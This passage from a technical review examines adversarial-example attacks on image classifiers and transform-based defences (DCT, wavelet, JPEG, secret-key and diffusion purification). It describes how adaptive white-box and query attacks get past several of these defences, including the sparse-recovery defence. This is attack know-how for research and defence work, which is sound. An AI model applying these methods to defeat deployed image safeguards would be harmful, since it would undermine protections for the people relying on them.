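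Shaham and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a white-box attacker uses the defender's own transform. Let the columns of $D$ be the patterns that the defence keeps. The attacker replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$D D^{\mathsf T} g,$$

which is the part of the gradient made of those patterns, and then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its sign. They did this for low-pass filtering, JPEG, two kinds of wavelet cleaning and principal component analysis, which finds a separate set of patterns for each image. But each attack met only the defence it was built for, so the test doesn't show what a different transform would have done.

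Taking the sign of each value also moves energy out of the chosen patterns, as in Maiya's single-frequency tests. In a row of four pixels, the slowest cosine wave is proportional to (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92). Its signs are (1, 1, −1, −1), a pattern with 15% of its energy in the fastest wave. A low-pass filter that kept only the slow wave would remove that 15%. A stricter attack would keep the whole perturbation inside the patterns that survive the filter.

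An attacker who knows or guesses the defender's transform could also switch to it, perhaps without weakening the attack much. Anshumaan and colleagues tried several wavelets in their white-box attack and found Haar the most effective. On Fashion-MNIST, Haar lowered accuracy from 87.88% to 58.36%, but its lead over the other wavelets was as small as 1.61 points, so the choice of wavelet made only a modest difference in that test.

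### A defence built on mismatch

Bafna and colleagues deliberately used two very different descriptions of an image. They considered an attacker who changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. The photograph is sparse in the DCT and the perturbation is sparse in the pixels, so an algorithm can try to separate them. Given the attacked image $y$, an assumed number $k$ of important DCT coefficients and a limit of $t$ changed pixels, it works roughly as follows:

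1. Subtract the current estimate of the perturbation from $y$ and compute the DCT.
2. Keep the $k$ largest coefficients and turn them back into pixels. This is the estimate of the picture.
3. Subtract that picture from $y$ and keep the $t$ largest differences as the new estimate of the perturbation.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose the picture is a flat row of four pixels at 0.5 and the attacker raises the first pixel to 1. With $k = t = 1$, the first estimate is a flat row at the average brightness, 0.625. The largest difference from $y$ is 0.375, at the first pixel. The algorithm subtracts this difference from $y$ and estimates the picture again, at 0.531. The next estimate is 0.508, and later ones approach 0.5. Keeping only the largest DCT coefficient once, without repeating these steps, would have left the row at 0.625.

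The proof shows that the algorithm closely recovers the main coefficients, however large the individual changes are, if the number of changed pixels is small compared with $n/k$. Here $n$ is the number of pixels and $k$ is the number of coefficients kept. But the proof's constants are too strict for the images in the experiments. For MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with 40 coefficients kept, the condition fails even for one changed pixel, so the evidence for the defence on digits is experimental.

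The defence looked promising in experiments in 2018. On Fashion-MNIST, one attack changed 30 pixels and cut accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the defence raised it to 83.1%. A Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the number of changed pixels cut accuracy from 87.8% to zero, and the defence raised it to 85.7%. The defence was less effective against the same attack on MNIST, where it restored accuracy to only 72.8%, compared with 99.0% before the attack.

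A modified version of the defence searched for a printed patch on ImageNet photographs. It treated each candidate block as the perturbation and looked for the one whose removal left the rest of the picture sparsest. The patch lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the defence raised it to 59.7%.

All these attacks were designed without taking the defence into account. Bafna and colleagues recognised that someone might design an image that becomes adversarial after correction, but it was unclear to them how, because they believed the defence had no usable gradient. They suggested starting the defence's algorithm from random values if such attacks appeared.

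Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the defence's gradient could be computed. They rewrote the defence's algorithm in software that computes derivatives automatically, put it in front of the classifier, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the defence made almost no difference.

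The attacker still changed individual pixels and the defence still worked in the DCT. Pixels and cosine waves overlap very little, so the mismatch should have helped the defence, but the white-box attacker could choose pixels whose combined effect survived the correction. A query attacker would have to find such combinations from the system's answers, which takes longer, though these results don't show how much longer.

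### Changes to pixels and changes to coefficients

In *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2025) counted how many pixel values and block-DCT coefficients changed when they processed face photographs. Their analysis seems to suggest that perturbations in a frequency domain are easier to destroy.

| Processing | DCT coefficients changed (%) | Pixel values changed (%) |
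|---|---|---|
| Fourfold resizing | 97.14 | 77.88 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 95.94 | 84.45 |

The count includes any change, however small. The total energy of the change is the same whether it is measured in pixels or coefficients. Pixel values may often stay the same because image files store them as whole numbers, while coefficients can change by tiny amounts. The table therefore doesn't show that cleaning removes more of an attack built on coefficients.

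Li and colleagues rely on this sensitivity to detect cleaning. They hide a 32-bit message in a photograph, along with a perturbation that stops image generators from learning the person's face. If someone cleans the photograph to remove the perturbation, the message breaks and the image-generation service refuses the photograph. A secret random mask assigns the message and the perturbation to different coefficients of 16 × 16 blocks.

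Their tests on this system clearly illustrate mismatch. The adversary does the cleaning, and tries to round away the protection without disturbing the message. An adversary who knew the mask but used 8 × 8 blocks left 31.8% of the message bits wrong, far above the limit of 3 in 32. One who used the right blocks but rounded every coefficient left 50.4% wrong, no better than chance. One who knew both the blocks and the mask got past the check, and protection succeeded only 33% of the time.

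Changing the block size spread the rounding over coefficients that it should not have changed. A defender could hope for the same effect when cleaning an attack, but an adversarial perturbation can lose much of its energy and still work, whereas the hidden message breaks if a few bits change.

Li and colleagues also show that an attack built in one domain can easily spread outside it. When they selected DCT coefficients but took the sign of the update in the pixels, 8.2% of the message bits were wrong, compared with 0.05% when they took the sign in the DCT. Many attacks described as frequency attacks use a pixel limit and the sign of the pixel change, so they probably never match a single transform exactly.

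Diffusion purifiers complicate the choice of domain further. Li and colleagues found that resizing mainly changed high frequencies, while GrIDPure, a purifier that repeats short rounds of noising and denoising, strongly changed low ones. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a perturbation that exploits a purifier's weaker control over high frequencies by pushing the fine detail of the purifier's output away from that of a clean picture. The perturbation is meant to distort the output, whereas an attack on a classifier is meant to cause a particular kind of error, so this doesn't contradict the success of smooth changes against DiffPure. But it suggests that an attacker can use a purifier's high frequencies as well.

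### Secret and random transforms

A defender can keep the transform secret rather than rely on the attacker having chosen a different one. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, propose a system in which each secret key determines a fixed change to the image, such as a new pixel order or a set of sign changes for the DCT coefficients. They train a separate classifier for each key and add up the predictions. The attacker knows the training data and the general design, but not the keys or the internal results.

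With 25 keys that rearranged the pixels, the system's error on CIFAR-10 was 39% on clean images and between 39.04% and 39.76% under three Carlini-Wagner attacks. The attacks barely increased the error, but the defence itself raised the error on clean images from the original classifier's 21% to 39%. With one key, the error was 47%. Changing the signs of all DCT coefficients gave similar results.

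Unlike thresholding, sign changes remove no information. They either turn a change of +0.2 in a coefficient into −0.2 or leave it alone, so its energy stays the same. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing what the classifier learned from the transformed images. That can stop a transfer attack, but a score-based attacker could still make small changes to the image and measure how the scores change. Taran and colleagues also describe hard thresholding in a secret part of the DCT, which does remove information.

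To preserve more of the picture, *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019) changes coefficient signs in only three of four equal DCT regions and leaves the region with the lowest frequencies unchanged. A low-frequency attacker would therefore not need the key to know what this step does to the perturbation, though the perturbation would still have to fool classifiers the attacker has not seen.

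*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to transform small blocks of pixels. One version shuffles the pixels within each block and trains the classifier on the shuffled images. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) builds on an earlier finding that some of these transformations, including pixel shuffling, can make attacks transfer less well between models with different keys, even when the models have the same architecture.

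A transform with a secret key doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who can send queries. The key does make it impractical to identify the transform by guess and check, since even a block of 4 × 4 pixels has about 21 trillion possible orders. But an attacker who uses the boundary attack, or trains a copy on the system's answers, doesn't need to identify the transform. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) therefore claims too much when it argues that, as long as the key stays secret, the attacker learns nothing useful about the model and the attack fails.

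Choosing a new transform at random for every query would make those answers less reliable. The attacker could then average over many transforms, as in expectation over transformation, and look for changes that most of them keep. In the flat four-pixel row, the contrast between the left and right halves survives in both the Haar transform and the DCT, so a defender who switches between the two would stop the finest patterns more reliably than this contrast.

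### Which combinations remain untested

Researchers have tested some combinations of attack and cleaning more than others. "Untested" in the table means that no test appears to have been published, though one may exist.

| Perturbation built from | JPEG or other DCT cleaning | Wavelet cleaning | Diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | transfer, gray-box, white-box and query attacks | transfer, gray-box and white-box attacks | transfer, gray-box, white-box and query attacks |
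| Low-frequency patterns | transfer and query attacks | untested | white-box and transfer attacks |
| Largest DCT coefficients | untested | untested | untested |
| Wavelet coefficients | finished images only | finished images only | untested |

The two entries marked "finished images only" come from Cai and colleagues and don't show what a wavelet attacker could do by querying the cleaned system. The attack on the largest DCT coefficients has the widest gap.

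Transform-based defences also have a gap against attacks that visibly change a large part of the picture. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), existing Fourier, DCT and wavelet denoisers target perturbations with a size limit and clean only the high frequencies, so they are unlikely to remove patches and textures made of larger blocks of colour.

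Newer tests cover more kinds of attack at once. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) sets out a protocol for models that read images and text. One of its attack sets contains five low-frequency attacks and three designed to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The protocol scores a defence by the most damaging attack on each page, then adds an attack that runs for 60 steps through the defence. This is a much harder test than a single attack on an undefended model. But the attacks differ in smoothness and in the processing they are designed to withstand, so the protocol doesn't isolate the effect of the transform.

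To isolate the effect of a different transform, an experimenter could run one query attack with patterns from pixels, the DCT, Haar wavelets and db45 wavelets, and send every query through each kind of cleaning. The perturbation limit and number of queries would have to stay the same throughout, and the thresholds would need adjusting until every cleaning step reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount. Otherwise, a transform that works because it removes more of the picture could seem to work because the attacker failed to anticipate it.
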